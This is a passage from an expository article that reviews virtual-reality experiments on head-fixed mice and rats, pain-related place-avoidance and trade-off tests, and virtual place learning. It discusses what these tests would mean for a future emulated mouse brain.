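# Virtual-reality experiments on live rodents as precedent for pain tests in simulated worlds

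## What a virtual-reality rig simulates and what stays real

In virtual-reality experiments on rodents, a mouse or rat runs on a treadmill while a computer shows it a scene that moves in step with its running. The apparatus, called a virtual-reality rig, usually holds the animal's head still, so it can run many metres along a virtual corridor while staying in place. Neuroscientists have used such rigs for about two decades, mostly to study navigation, memory and decision-making. In many experiments the animal receives water at a certain point in the corridor, and in some it receives something unpleasant there, such as an electric shock to the tail.

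Virtual-reality experiments on live mice are the nearest anyone has come to testing for pain in an emulated mouse, a mouse brain running as software, though few of the people running them had that in mind. Researchers rely on two behavioural tests to tell whether an animal feels pain or only pulls away by reflex. In a place-avoidance test, they look at whether the animal stays away from a place where something hurt it. In a motivational trade-off test, they look at whether it will put up with more of something unpleasant for a larger reward. Unless an emulated mouse were connected to a robot, it could avoid only simulated places and give up only simulated rewards. Nobody knows whether the two tests would still measure pain under those conditions, and there is no emulated mouse to try them on. In the virtual-reality experiments, part of the world is artificial, but the animal is an ordinary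 mouse, whose capacity for pain few people doubt.

### One pass through the loop

The rig in *Inferring spikes from calcium imaging in dopamine neurons* is typical. The mouse stands on a polystyrene ball 20 centimetres across, which floats on a cushion of air so that the mouse can turn it with its legs. When the mouse runs forward, the ball rolls backward. An optical sensor under the ball measures the roll, and a small circuit board sends the measurement to a computer. A program called ViRMEn converts it into movement through the virtual environment and redraws the view, which a projector shows on a curved screen covering 270 degrees of the horizon. The mouse sees the walls slide past and runs on or slows down, and the cycle repeats. When the mouse earns a reward, the computer sends an electrical pulse to a valve, which releases a drop of water from a tube just in front of the mouse's mouth.

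Thurley (2022), in *Naturalistic neuroscience and virtual reality*, calls a virtual-reality setup a closed loop when what the animal does determines what it sees next. In an open loop, the scene plays like a film, whatever the animal does. The difference matters a good deal for pain tests, because a mouse in an open loop could still show fear, for instance by freezing, but it could not avoid a place it feared, since its actions would not change the scene.

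Virtual tracks and hardware vary between laboratories. The tracks in *Distinct catecholaminergic pathways projecting to hippocampal CA1 transmit contrasting signals* are 2 or 3 metres long, while those in *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex* are 8, 10 and 18 metres. Some rigs use a wheel or a ball that turns only forward and backward, which is enough for a straight corridor. The rig in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* has a larger ball, 16 inches across but hollowed out to weigh only 65 grams, and three flat screens about 13 centimetres from the mouse. According to Isaacson, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *MouseGoggles*, screens generally stand 10 to 30 centimetres away, the range in which a mouse can focus. Their own design replaces the big screens with a small display and a lens in front of each eye.

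The display always lags slightly behind the animal's movement. The software in *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex* runs its loop about 60 times a second. Isaacson and colleagues report 80 frames a second for their headset, with a total delay of less than 130 milliseconds between a movement and the matching change on the display. If a mouse runs at 20 centimetres a second, a delay of 130 milliseconds would put the scene about 2.6 centimetres behind its correct position. That error is small on a 2-metre track and should do little harm to an experiment that pairs a stretch of corridor with a shock or a drink. Isaacson and colleagues warn that the delay may be too long for experiments that have to keep up with eye movements.

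These rigs mostly simulate sight. The mouse still smells the laboratory, feels polystyrene under its feet and hears the valve click. Sight is an odd sense to pick for a mouse, which would count as legally blind by human standards (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation*, 2025). Thurley notes that for animals less visual than primates or flying insects, a convincing artificial world would depend more on sound, touch and smell. So when a mouse doesn't treat a virtual place as it would a real one, the cause may be that the rig leaves out other senses.

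### Why experimenters fix the head

Experimenters fix the animal's head in place so that they can observe the activity of single neurons. Virtual reality itself does not require this, and some systems let the animal turn or even walk about freely. The standard instrument for observing the neurons is a two-photon microscope, which scans a laser through living brain tissue and detects light from neurons that researchers have genetically altered to glow more brightly when active. A neuron's cell body is around a hundredth of a millimetre wide, so a slight movement of the head is enough to move it out of view. A surgeon therefore attaches a small plate to the skull that locks into a holder above the treadmill, so the mouse can run but cannot turn or move its head.

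Head fixation gives the experimenter a view of the brain that is hard to get otherwise. Zanichelli and colleagues put the record for head-fixed mice at about a million neurons imaged at once, though at only two images a second. A microscope light enough for a mouse to carry, at under 3 grams, can image roughly a thousand. Head fixation also helps with optogenetic stimulation, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then use light to activate them. With two-photon equipment, they can target almost individual cells. For pain research, stimulation matters as much as imaging because it lets an experimenter activate neurons that carry an unpleasant signal without touching the animal's skin.

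The case for clamping the animal's head is getting weaker. In 2022 Thurley expected this to happen as portable equipment improved, and EARA's *Device allows brain research in mice in their natural environments* describes a wireless implant from Cornell University that records brain activity in mice moving about outdoors and stimulates their brains with light, for three to nine hours at a stretch. But the large cell-by-cell recordings still come from animals that cannot move their heads, as does most of the evidence from virtual reality.

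The organs of balance in the inner ear normally signal every turn and change of speed, but Thurley explains that they give no natural signal of either when a mouse's head is fixed. On a ball, the animal also has to push sideways unnaturally with its legs to turn the scene. The mismatch between what the animal sees and what its body senses alters the firing of place cells, the neurons in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is at a particular location. The restraint may itself be stressful, which is a problem for a test meant to detect distress.

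An emulated mouse would not need a head clamp, because researchers could read and alter any part of it. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) list this access among the advantages of simulated animals in *The embodied brain*. The emulated mouse might well still lack a sense of balance, unless someone programmed one.

### What counts as an emulation

Most programs that imitate animals are not emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues use a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation, in their strict sense, produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by running the same internal causal process as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may copy the writer's style very well, but if you ask about a childhood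 memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory, or report that there was none. Similarly, in a pain test, a program trained to copy the movements of mice might avoid a place where mice get shocked simply because mice did so in its training data. There would be much reason to think the avoidance had the same cause as in a mouse only if the program were an emulation.

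Zanichelli and colleagues set a baseline, which they call a minimal brain emulation, with requirements for features such as how accurate the wiring is, how varied the cell types are, whether connections can change, and the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits. A model that meets the baseline is a candidate, but how faithfully it matches a real brain is a separate question. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 percent of the neurons.

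As of December 2026, nobody has presented a mouse emulation that could take a pain test. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece whose connections researchers have densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, that imaging the whole brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the traced wiring would cost another $7–21 billion. The correction estimate is probably too high now, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre.

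The projects in the news fall short in different ways. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, researchers have simulated a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, but the cortex is at rest and the other parts of the brain are missing. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the startup Eon Systems presented what it called a complete fruit-fly brain in a virtual body in March 2026 and plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, discussing the wave of virtual flies that followed later that year, writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". *Mus siliconus* (Oota, Yokota and Mori, 2026) proposes a combined model of a mouse's nerves, muscles and sense of touch. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*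 (2026) presents a simulated rat that learns to walk and change gait, at what its abstract calls "an intermediate level of abstraction".

If researchers build a mouse emulation, they will probably first test it in something like a virtual-reality rig. Zanichelli and colleagues already suggest a standard set of virtual environments for testing simulated mice on foraging, social contact and escape from predators, but they don't include pain.

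### Five parts, each real or simulated

Going from a live mouse in an ordinary cage to an emulated mouse in a virtual one involves several separate steps. A pain test of the kind described above has five components. In the table, "simulated" describes any artificial stand-in, including an emulation.

| Part of the test | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Walls, floor and objects that the animal can touch | A scene that software draws and updates |
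| Punisher or reward | A shock, an air puff or a drink reaches the body | The scene merely depicts the event, or an experimenter stimulates neurons to stand in for it |
| Bodily need | The animal is short of water or food | Stimulated neurons, or a number in a program, create the drive without the shortage |
| Body | A living body with its own sense organs | A physics model with computed sense signals |
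| Brain | Living tissue | An emulation |

Brain and body get separate rows because builders of simulated animals treat them separately. Wang-Chen and Ramdya divide such models into a neural controller and a mechanical body, and researchers can improve either one without the other. The second row combines two different substitutes, pictures of danger and direct stimulation of neurons. A mouse that backs away from a virtual cliff has seen a picture, which its brain must interpret as a threat. Stimulating neurons directly skips that step. Thurley describes an experiment on the nematode worm *C. elegans* in which researchers used light to activate neurons that respond to osmotic conditions, making a location unpleasant even though nothing unpleasant was there. Only the punisher was artificial, while the worm, its body and its surroundings were real.

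A live animal brings its own bodily needs to the experiment, and water is a reward only if the animal wants it. Zanichelli and colleagues list drinking and feeding among the behaviours whose responsible neurons have been identified by optogenetic experiments, so a researcher can at least try to create thirst or hunger in an animal that has had enough water and food.

In the set-up of *Distinct catecholaminergic pathways projecting to hippocampal CA1 transmit contrasting signals*, a thirsty mouse runs on a polystyrene wheel, and a sensor on the wheel controls its movement along a virtual corridor 2 or 3 metres long. Laboratories commonly restrict a mouse's water for such work so that it will run for a small drink. At the end of the corridor, a valve clicks and a spout gives the mouse 4 microlitres of water, less than a tenth of an ordinary drop. The scene pauses for a second and a half while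 the mouse drinks, and then the software returns it to the start for another lap.

This experiment replaces only one of the five parts, and only partly. The corridor is artificial, but the spout and the click belong to the real room. The water and the thirst are real, and the mouse has an ordinary brain and a real body, though the body lacks its normal balance signals. If the mouse learns to slow down and lick as it nears the end of the corridor, it has learned to expect real water at a virtual place, or perhaps only after a certain amount of running, since every lap is the same length. This does not show that virtual water would also work as a reward.

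A mouse in a real corridor can walk to the water, but in a virtual-reality rig the spout is always in front of its mouth, and only the program links the water to a place. Similarly, a mouse with an electrode on its tail cannot get away from the electrode. It can only move or stay still in the virtual scene, which determines when the current comes on.

For an emulated mouse on the same track, everything that stays real for a live mouse would be simulated. The water would be an event in a program that lowers a variable representing thirst, and the legs that carried the mouse to the water would be part of the same computation.

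If a test is valid when all five parts are real, which replacements have experiments shown to leave it valid? A test is valid to the degree that its result tracks the state it is supposed to measure, here pain or distress. A replacement can reduce validity in two ways. The animal may suffer but not show it, for example because it never recognises the virtual place as a place. Or it may keep avoiding and making trade-offs as before, even though the suffering that used to drive the behaviour is gone. Seeing the usual behaviour in a rig is evidence against the first failure, but much weaker evidence against the second.

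The brain, body, surroundings, punisher or reward, and need can each be real or artificial, which makes 32 combinations, including an ordinary cage and a fully emulated mouse. Experiments on live rodents can reach only eight of them, because the brain and body are always real. Experimenters also can't always infer the result for one combination from the results for others. For example, even if mice avoid a virtual place after a real shock, and a real place after artificial brain stimulation, experimenters would need a third experiment to find out whether mice avoid a virtual place when the punishment is also artificial.

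## Place avoidance and trade-off tests in real enclosures

Pain researchers developed both tests with all five parts real. A live rodent walks about in a box, and the punisher (the unpleasant event) reaches its body. The researchers wanted a better measure of pain than reflexes. The standard method is to warm a rodent's paw with a beam of light, or press it with plastic hairs of increasing stiffness, and note when the paw jerks back. Cobos and Portillo-Salido (2013) argue in *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* that such measures capture only a limited part of what pain does to an animal. The spinal cord can produce a withdrawal reflex without the brain, so the reflex is poor evidence that the animal felt pain.

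### Four days in a three-compartment box

In the standard place test, an animal gets a painful treatment in one place and, after the treatment has ended, chooses where to spend its time. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2011) ran this test in *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture*, using a box with three connected compartments that looked and felt different to the rat. On day 1, each rat wandered freely for 15 minutes while the researchers timed how long it spent in each compartment. On day 2, they shut the rat in one of the end compartments for 45 minutes without hurting it. On day 3, they injected its hind paw with formalin, a formaldehyde solution that causes pain for about an hour, and shut it in the opposite end compartment for 45 minutes. On day 4, the rat again wandered freely for 15 minutes, with no injection.

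The avoidance score is the drop in time spent in the formalin compartment:

score = time on day 1 − time on day 4

In one group of rats, the average time in that compartment fell from 304.9 seconds before the injection (about a third of the session) to 183.7 seconds afterwards (about a fifth), a score of 121.2 seconds.

Preferences also drift for other reasons, so the score needs a comparison group. In another experiment by the same team, rats given formalin scored 119.5 seconds, while rats given salt water instead scored 27.2, a drop small enough to be chance. The sign of the score depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between laboratories. Drake, Steel and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of cortical control over the descending pain modulatory system*, subtract the earlier time from the later one, so they report a score of −82.9 seconds for rats that avoided a chamber.

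How the experimenter chooses the chamber for the painful treatment also matters. Jarrin, Pandit and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Role of Anterior Cingulate Cortical Glutamatergic Neurons in Pain-Related Aversion Learning*, gave the formalin in whichever chamber each rat had preferred on the first day. A rat that had preferred a chamber by chance would probably have spent less time there on day 4 anyway, so this design depends heavily on its comparison group. Yi and colleagues chose the compartment at random. Goltseker and Barak (2018), in *Flood-conditioned place aversion as a novel non-pharmacological aversive learning procedure in mice*, balanced the assignment and excluded any mouse that initially spent over 70 percent of its time on one side.

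All of these are tests of conditioned place avoidance, in which the animal stays away from a place where nothing is hurting it any more. In real-time place avoidance, the unpleasant stimulus continues during the test. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version for rats with one sore hind paw, in a box that is dark on one side and light on the other. Rats normally prefer the dark. The experimenter pokes the sore paw whenever the rat is on the dark side and the healthy paw whenever it is on the light side. Control animals spend about 20 to 40 percent of the time in the light, and animals with a sore paw spend 60 to 100 percent.

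Real-time avoidance is more than a reflex, since the rat gives up a place it likes, which pulling its paw away would not require. But the rat needs little memory, because it could simply move each time a poke hurts and stop moving when the pokes become bearable. In the conditioned version, the animal must have linked the pain to the place and still remember the link a day later.

### From avoidance to unpleasantness

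Cobos and Portillo-Salido review experiments in which rodents avoided places paired with formalin in the paw, acetic acid in the abdomen, or carrageenan, which inflames tissue. Painkillers weaken the avoidance, often at doses too low to change the reflexes. In Fuchs and colleagues' light-and-dark box, a low dose of morphine reduced the time that rats with nerve injuries spent on the light side, but did not raise the pressure needed to make them withdraw the paw. If the avoidance were only a slow by-product of the reflex, the two should have changed together.

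The most direct evidence that avoidance follows the unpleasantness of pain involves the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Surgeons have cut into it to treat people whose pain nothing else relieved. According to Fuchs and colleagues, these patients can still locate a painful stimulus but are less distressed by it. In one series, 22 of 35 patients with terminal cancer and 48 of 77 with other kinds of pain got significant relief. Rats can't describe such a change, but the human cases suggest a prediction that researchers can test in them. If place avoidance depends on how bad the pain feels, damage to this region should reduce the avoidance without changing how the paw reacts.

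Joshua Johansen, Howard Fields and Barton Manning tested the prediction in *The affective component of pain in rodents* (2001), which introduced the formalin version of the test. Rats with damage to the front part of the region avoided the formalin chamber less, though they still lifted, licked and flinched the injected paw. Damage further back did not have this effect. Yi and colleagues later got the same result. Their lesioned rats had an average score of −49.1 seconds, against 121.2 for rats that had the surgery without the damage. In separate groups, the lesions hardly changed how long rats held the paw up (624 seconds against 596), but licking fell from 440 seconds to 363, so the effect was not entirely limited to avoidance.

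Fuchs and colleagues saw the same pattern in real-time avoidance. Nerve-injured rats spent 60 to 65 percent of the time on the light side before cingulate lesions and about 30 percent afterwards, while the paw stayed just as sensitive. They also describe the reverse case, in which damage to the part of the somatosensory cortex that handles touch from the hind paws altered the paw reactions but not avoidance. Together these results make it hard to argue that avoidance is simply more fragile than the paw reactions and disappears after any brain damage.

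A lesion is permanent, so a lesioned rat is still impaired on the day of the final choice. Jarrin and colleagues avoided this problem by using light to silence cingulate neurons only during the hour after the formalin injection. The rats reacted to the injection as usual and moved around as much as the other rats, but neither males nor females showed avoidance in the free choice a day later. *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* extends the lesion result to mice.

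Virtual-reality experiments often punish animals with electric shocks, which surely hurt, but the best evidence that avoidance tracks unpleasantness comes from formalin pain. *Activation of extracellular signal regulated kinase* reports that after an enzyme pathway in the anterior cingulate cortex was blocked, rats no longer learned to avoid a chamber paired with formalin, but still learned to avoid one where they had received foot shocks. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* cites a similar difference after lesions, along with older work in which numbing a nearby bundle of fibres reduced formalin pain but not shock pain. The region may matter more for lasting pain than for brief pain.

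### Preference for a place where pain stopped

Experimenters can also reverse the test by giving an animal already in pain a painkiller in one chamber and later checking whether it prefers that chamber. In *Ablation of TRPV1+ Afferent Terminals by Capsaicin Mediates Long-Lasting Analgesia*, mice with an injured facial nerve received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in the part of the brainstem that takes in pain signals from the face. Their time in the lidocaine chamber rose from 331 seconds to 462. In a second group with the same injury, the researchers had injected capsaicin into the face two weeks earlier to destroy the endings of pain fibres there. That group's time went from 336 seconds to 343, presumably because the mice had little pain left to relieve. Mice without the injury also showed less preference than the injured mice that had not received capsaicin, so the lidocaine was probably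 not just pleasant in itself.

In one case, the relief test matched results in patients where the reflex tests did not. Adenosine makes nerve-injured rats less sensitive to touch, which a reflex test would count as pain relief. But Cobos and Portillo-Salido report that these rats do not prefer a chamber where they received the drug. They also report that adenosine reduces sensitivity to touch in patients without reducing their overall pain. Clonidine, an established painkiller, gave a less clear result in *Cingulate Alpha-2A Adrenoceptors Mediate the Effects of Clonidine on Spontaneous Pain*. Two weeks after a nerve injury, it made mice slower to withdraw a paw from pressure but did not make them prefer the chamber where they received it. The mice may have had no continuous pain by then, or the drug may have failed to relieve it.

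### What an animal will put up with

In one trade-off test that Cobos and Portillo-Salido describe, rodents must press their faces against a hot surface to reach sweetened condensed milk. After an injection that makes the face sore, they avoid the heat much more, and a small dose of morphine fully reverses this.

In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) put mice that had fasted overnight into a chamber where liquid food stood on a metal grid and the rest of the floor was insulated. The mice had to step onto the grid and stay there to eat. With no current in the grid, they went to the food quickly. A current of 0.12 milliamps was enough to reduce their eating during the 15-minute trial, and 0.7 milliamps reduced it by a similar amount.

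The two currents had similar effects on food intake but very different effects on the mice's movements. At 0.12 milliamps, the mice repeatedly stepped forward and retreated at the border of the grid. At 0.7 milliamps, they mostly stayed away, which Phua and colleagues attributed to intense fear. The researchers chose the weaker current for their later experiments because the mice's back-and-forth movement looked like a real conflict between hunger and pain.

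They then silenced neurons that carry pain signals from the brainstem to the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in appetite, and the mice ate more despite the shock. The mice also ate more with the current off, so the silencing may have strengthened their drive to eat. In a trade-off test like this, mice may eat more because the shock bothers them less or because they want the food more, and the amount eaten does not show which.

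In *A Corticothalamic Circuit Trades off Speed for Safety during Decision-Making*, Choi, Husić and colleagues (2022) trained eight thirsty mice to run along a track 120 centimetres long, including a start box at one end and a goal box at the other. The goal box held 10 microlitres of sugar water. After four days of safe trials, the researchers electrified the goal box floor at 0.05 milliamps for one day, 0.075 for two days and 0.1 for two more. They filmed each mouse and noted when it paused on the track and whether it then went on or turned back.

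Choi and colleagues analysed these choices with a model in which evidence for each option builds up from a random starting level between 0 and *A*, and the animal acts on whichever option first reaches a threshold *b*. They measured caution as *b* − *A*/2, the distance from the average starting level to the threshold. Mice took longer to decide when danger was close, whereas a reflex would not normally take longer as the threat got nearer. In the model, greater caution accounted for the delay.

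Neither experiment is a complete trade-off test, though. Phua and colleagues varied the shock in their basic comparison but kept the mice equally hungry. Choi and colleagues kept both the thirst and the sugar the same, and because they raised the current from day to day, the mice had always had more experience of being shocked by the time they faced a stronger shock. They mention that mice also learn the task when they aren't thirsty, so they could have compared thirsty mice with others at the same current to see whether mice accept more shock when the drink is worth more to them.

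Experiments on hermit crabs did include this kind of comparison. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were more likely to leave a less favoured kind of shell than a favoured one. Barry Magee and Elwood found in 2016 that shocked crabs were less likely to leave when the water smelled of a predator.

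Researchers who study animal sentience value such results because a fixed reflex would produce the same response to the same shock, however good the shell was. To respond as the crabs did, an animal has to combine information about the shock and what it stands to lose somewhere more central than the nerves that detect the shock. A 2021 review for the British government by Jonathan Birch and colleagues, which assessed crabs, octopuses and their relatives, made motivational trade-offs one of its eight criteria for sentience. But a trade-off is direct evidence only that the animal weighs one thing against another. It takes a further inference to conclude that the animal weighs them by how they feel, and that inference is much easier to accept for a mouse than for a short program that compares two numbers.

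### Fear, memory, movement and dislike

Nothing hurts the animal on the last day of a conditioned test, so it may well avoid the chamber out of fear. But it must have learned that fear from something, so the test is evidence about how the animal felt during the pairing, and only indirectly about how it feels during the choice. If it learned the fear from pain, a painkiller given during the pairing should prevent the avoidance, even when the drug has worn off by the last day.

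Fear is a bigger problem in trade-off tests, where it acts at the same time as the pain. In the Vogel test, a common design, a thirsty rodent gets a mild shock after every few licks from a spout, and the experimenter counts how many shocks it accepts. In *Preclinical and clinical evidence on the approach-avoidance conflict evaluation* (2022), Rusconi, Rossetti and colleagues treat such tests as measures of anxiety and sensitivity to reward. A drug might make an animal accept more shocks by reducing its anxiety, even though each shock hurts as much as before.

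A memory failure is harder to rule out, because an animal that suffered in a chamber but has forgotten where it suffered will not avoid it. Fuchs and colleagues thought it unlikely that morphine in the cingulate cortex had merely interfered with learning, partly because memory problems usually follow damage further back in the cingulate. The enzyme experiment provides better evidence against this explanation. The treated rats still learned to avoid the shock chamber and a chamber paired with U69,593, a drug that rats dislike although it causes no pain, so they could evidently still learn about bad places in general.

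In *Adrenergic signalling to astrocytes in anterior cingulate cortex*, Iqbal, Lei and colleagues (2023) trained rats to avoid a place where the researchers had inflated a small balloon in their bowels. After the researchers destroyed neurons that supply the brain with noradrenaline, the rats avoided the place less, but their reflex to the balloon and their avoidance of the drug U69,593 stayed normal. Others have read nearly the same pattern as a loss of unpleasantness, but Iqbal and colleagues interpret it as a failure of memory for painful events. In support, they found that silencing noradrenaline neurons shortly before the final choice also reduced avoidance, even though those rats' brains had worked normally during training. So a brain treatment can reduce avoidance without making the original experience any less bad.

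Problems with movement are easier to rule out. A drowsy animal may stay where it is, and one that can't walk properly won't avoid anything. Cobos and Portillo-Salido recommend counting how often the animal crosses between two neutral plates. In *The Operant Plantar Thermal Assay*, mice could collect a reward in a painfully hot chamber. Clonidine made them spend more time in the reward zone without changing how far they walked, so a general effect on activity is an unlikely explanation.

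Animals also avoid things that are unpleasant but not painful. Goltseker and Barak slowly flooded a compartment with 2 centimetres of water at 18 to 20 °C while a mouse was inside, and after two or three sessions the mice avoided the compartment. Iqbal and colleagues describe the balloon pressure they used as below the threshold for pain, but their rats still avoided the place. Avoidance alone therefore shows only that the state was bad for the animal (negative valence). To call it pain, an experimenter needs to know that the punisher causes pain or that painkillers remove the avoidance. For some purposes the difference hardly matters, since distress without pain is still a reason for concern.

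Failure to avoid a place is weak evidence that nothing bad happened there. When Goltseker and Barak put mice straight into a compartment that already held the same cool water, the mice did not avoid it later. Perhaps they had never experienced the compartment dry, so it seemed like a different place on the test day. Mice also showed no avoidance after one flooding or after four. Small changes in procedure can hide a real aversion, and moving the test to a virtual corridor is a much larger change.

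### Controls for a sound test

- The experimenter measures the animal's preferences before any pairing, then assigns the punisher to a place at random or in balanced numbers.
- A comparison group goes through the same handling and confinement without the punisher.
- The punisher is off during the final choice. If it is still on, the result counts as real-time avoidance only.
- A separate measurement shows that the animal can move normally when nothing unpleasant is happening.
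- The animal can learn and remember some other association with a place, preferably a bad one.
- A painkiller given during the pairing weakens the later avoidance, at a dose that leaves movement and memory intact.
- Something unpleasant but painless serves as a comparison, if the claim is about pain in particular.
- In a trade-off test, the experimenter varies the reward or the need at a fixed level of punishment, and varies the punishment at a fixed level of reward.

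## Learning rewarded places on a virtual track

A place-avoidance test works only if the animal can tell places apart and remember which is which. Researchers can easily assume this in a box with compartments, because the floor, walls and smell all change when the rat walks through a door. In a virtual corridor only the picture changes, and a mouse might see it as just a moving pattern.

Researchers have mostly used rewards to study virtual places. Head-fixed mice do not start exploring a virtual corridor on their own. According to *A contextual fear conditioning paradigm in head-fixed mice exploring virtual reality*, they need about 10 to 14 days of training, with restricted water and small drinks as rewards, before they run several laps a minute. Because a mouse has usually been collecting water in the corridor for a week or two before anyone punishes it there, a virtual test has no real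 equivalent of day 1 in the three-compartment box, when the rats were still untrained.

### Licking before the drink arrives

To test their headset, Isaacson and colleagues trained ten thirsty mice for five days on a virtual track 1.5 metres long. The walls had vertical stripes for the first half-metre, spots for the next and horizontal stripes for the last, and a black tower stood at 0.9 metres. Five mice got their drink at the 0.5-metre mark and the other five at 1 metre. On days 1 and 2 the drink came automatically. From day 3, after the first three laps of each session, a mouse had to lick within 25 centimetres of its reward point to get the drink. On days 4 and 5 the researchers also withheld the drink on a random fifth of the laps.

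The evidence of learning comes from the unrewarded laps, because a mouse that has just tasted water keeps licking wherever it is. On those laps, a median of 46.3 percent of licks fell in the half-metre around the mouse's own reward point, against 28.6 percent in a control zone of the same length. If the mice had licked evenly along the track, each zone would have received 35.7 percent. The two groups had different reward points, so a general preference for one part of the track can't explain the result. The mice had learned something about where water came, though more than half of their licks still fell outside the zone around their reward point.

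It is less clear what the mice had learned. Both reward points lay exactly where the wall pattern changed, so a mouse could have licked in response to the change. It could also have judged how far it had run, since every lap began at the same point. The experiment rules out neither explanation. The second is more worrying for a pain test, because a mouse relying on distance might do equally well in the dark, while licking at a pattern change is at least a response to the virtual surroundings.

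In *Hippocampus-Dependent Goal Localization by Head-Fixed Mice in Virtual Reality* (2017), Sato, Kawano and colleagues tested the landmark explanation by removing landmarks. Their mice ran along a 120-centimetre virtual track and had to stop for a second and a half in a 20-centimetre target zone, marked by green panels, to get water. Training raised their success rate from 34 to 78 percent of laps. Removing the large distant objects hardly changed performance. Removing the green panels lowered it, so many of the mice had been relying on them. But 4 of the 11 mice did just as well with both the panels and the distant objects removed. Sato and colleagues suspect that these mice kept track of their own movement, perhaps starting from a change in the wall pattern 40 centimetres along the track.

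In another experiment, the researchers moved the target zone and its panels, then later moved them again. After the second move, the mice briefly resumed stopping at the original site, which had had no panels or water for several sessions. So the mice had some memory of the site that didn't depend on the panels, though they could again have found it from the distance they had run.

The mice needed the hippocampus for this task. After Sato and colleagues infused the hippocampus with a drug that blocks fast excitatory signals, the mice ran as far as before but spent much less time in the target zone. They recovered within three days. Mice lacking a protein called Shank2, which learn poorly in a real-world maze, also learned poorly on the virtual track. Whatever cues an individual mouse relies on, it seems to use some of the same brain mechanisms to learn virtual and real places.

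An experimenter can rule out pure counting by making the correct distance depend on the scenery. *Spatial coding dysfunction and network instability in the aging medial entorhinal cortex* describes an experiment in which two versions of a corridor alternated unpredictably, and the location of the hidden reward zone depended on the version. A mouse had to recognise the context, the set of cues that identified its surroundings, to know where to lick. It could still have counted distance, but only after looking at the corridor. Old mice did worse at this task than young ones.

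### Unmarked places in open arenas

Counting is hard to rule out in a corridor because there is only one route. The Morris water maze, the standard test of spatial memory in rodents, avoids this problem. A rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. It starts from different points on different trials, so no single distance or sequence of turns will get it to the platform, and it has to navigate by objects around the room.

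Cushman, Aharoni and colleagues (2013), in *Multisensory Control of Multimodal Behavior*, tested six rats in a dry, virtual version of the water maze. A harness held each rat's body in place on a ball but left its head free. The rat began each trial at one of four points on a virtual platform and had to reach an unmarked zone, where it got sugar water. It could find the zone only by using distant pictures and sounds. The rats' routes became shorter within a few sessions. When the researchers then turned the reward off for about four and a half minutes, the rats searched mainly around the place where the zone had been.

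This rules out the rat finding the goal by counting a single distance, and there was no landmark there to guide it. Memorising a separate route from each of the four starting points would not explain why it kept returning to the right area during the unrewarded search. The rat may have moved about until the distant pictures looked as they had when it was rewarded, which would be a simple method but still a memory of a place.

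Five rats then did the task with only two distant pictures or only two distant sounds. With pictures, they spent 59.6 percent of their time in the correct quarter of the arena. With sounds, they spent 23.9 percent there, about chance level, and ran in circles at a fixed distance from the edge. Yet in both versions they checked the spout more often near the hidden zone. So the rats had learned something about the location from the sounds and used it when they licked, but not when they steered. In a pain test, an animal might likewise tense up or stop licking in the dangerous place but still run through it at its usual speed. An experimenter who measured only position would then conclude that it had learned nothing.

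The fading-beacon task in *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2018) controls more strictly for memorised routes. A swivelling holder clamped the mouse's head but let the animal turn all the way round on its ball, while screens on all sides showed a square arena. Rewards came in sets of four. The first three appeared at random points, marked by visible beacons. The fourth was always in the same place, and its beacon faded over training until nothing marked it. The mouse therefore set off for the fourth reward from a new point on every round, so a counted distance or memorised route would not have helped. After two to three weeks of daily training, the 11 mice headed for the unmarked fourth location and spent far more time in that quarter of the arena than in any other.

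Experimenters can never fully rule out that an animal in a real arena is using smells or scratches near the goal to find it. In a virtual arena the spout travels with the animal, so the smell of sugar water can't mark the goal. The two open-arena results are therefore cleaner in that respect than their real-world equivalents. But both experiments gave the animal more freedom to move than most rigs do, so neither shows that a mouse with a completely immobile head could learn an unmarked place in an open arena.

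### Place cells on real and virtual tracks

Recordings from place cells in the hippocampus provide evidence that does not depend on what the animal does with its legs or tongue. The stretch in which a place cell fires is its place field. To measure how closely a cell's firing is tied to location, researchers usually divide the track into *N* short bins and calculate the spatial information in bits per spike:

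information = Σ *Pᵢ* (*λᵢ*/*λ*) log₂(*λᵢ*/*λ*)

Here *Pᵢ* is the share of time the animal spends in bin *i*, *λᵢ* is the cell's firing rate in that bin, and *λ* is its average rate. A cell that fires equally everywhere scores 0. If the animal spends equal time everywhere, a cell that fires only in one tenth of the track scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

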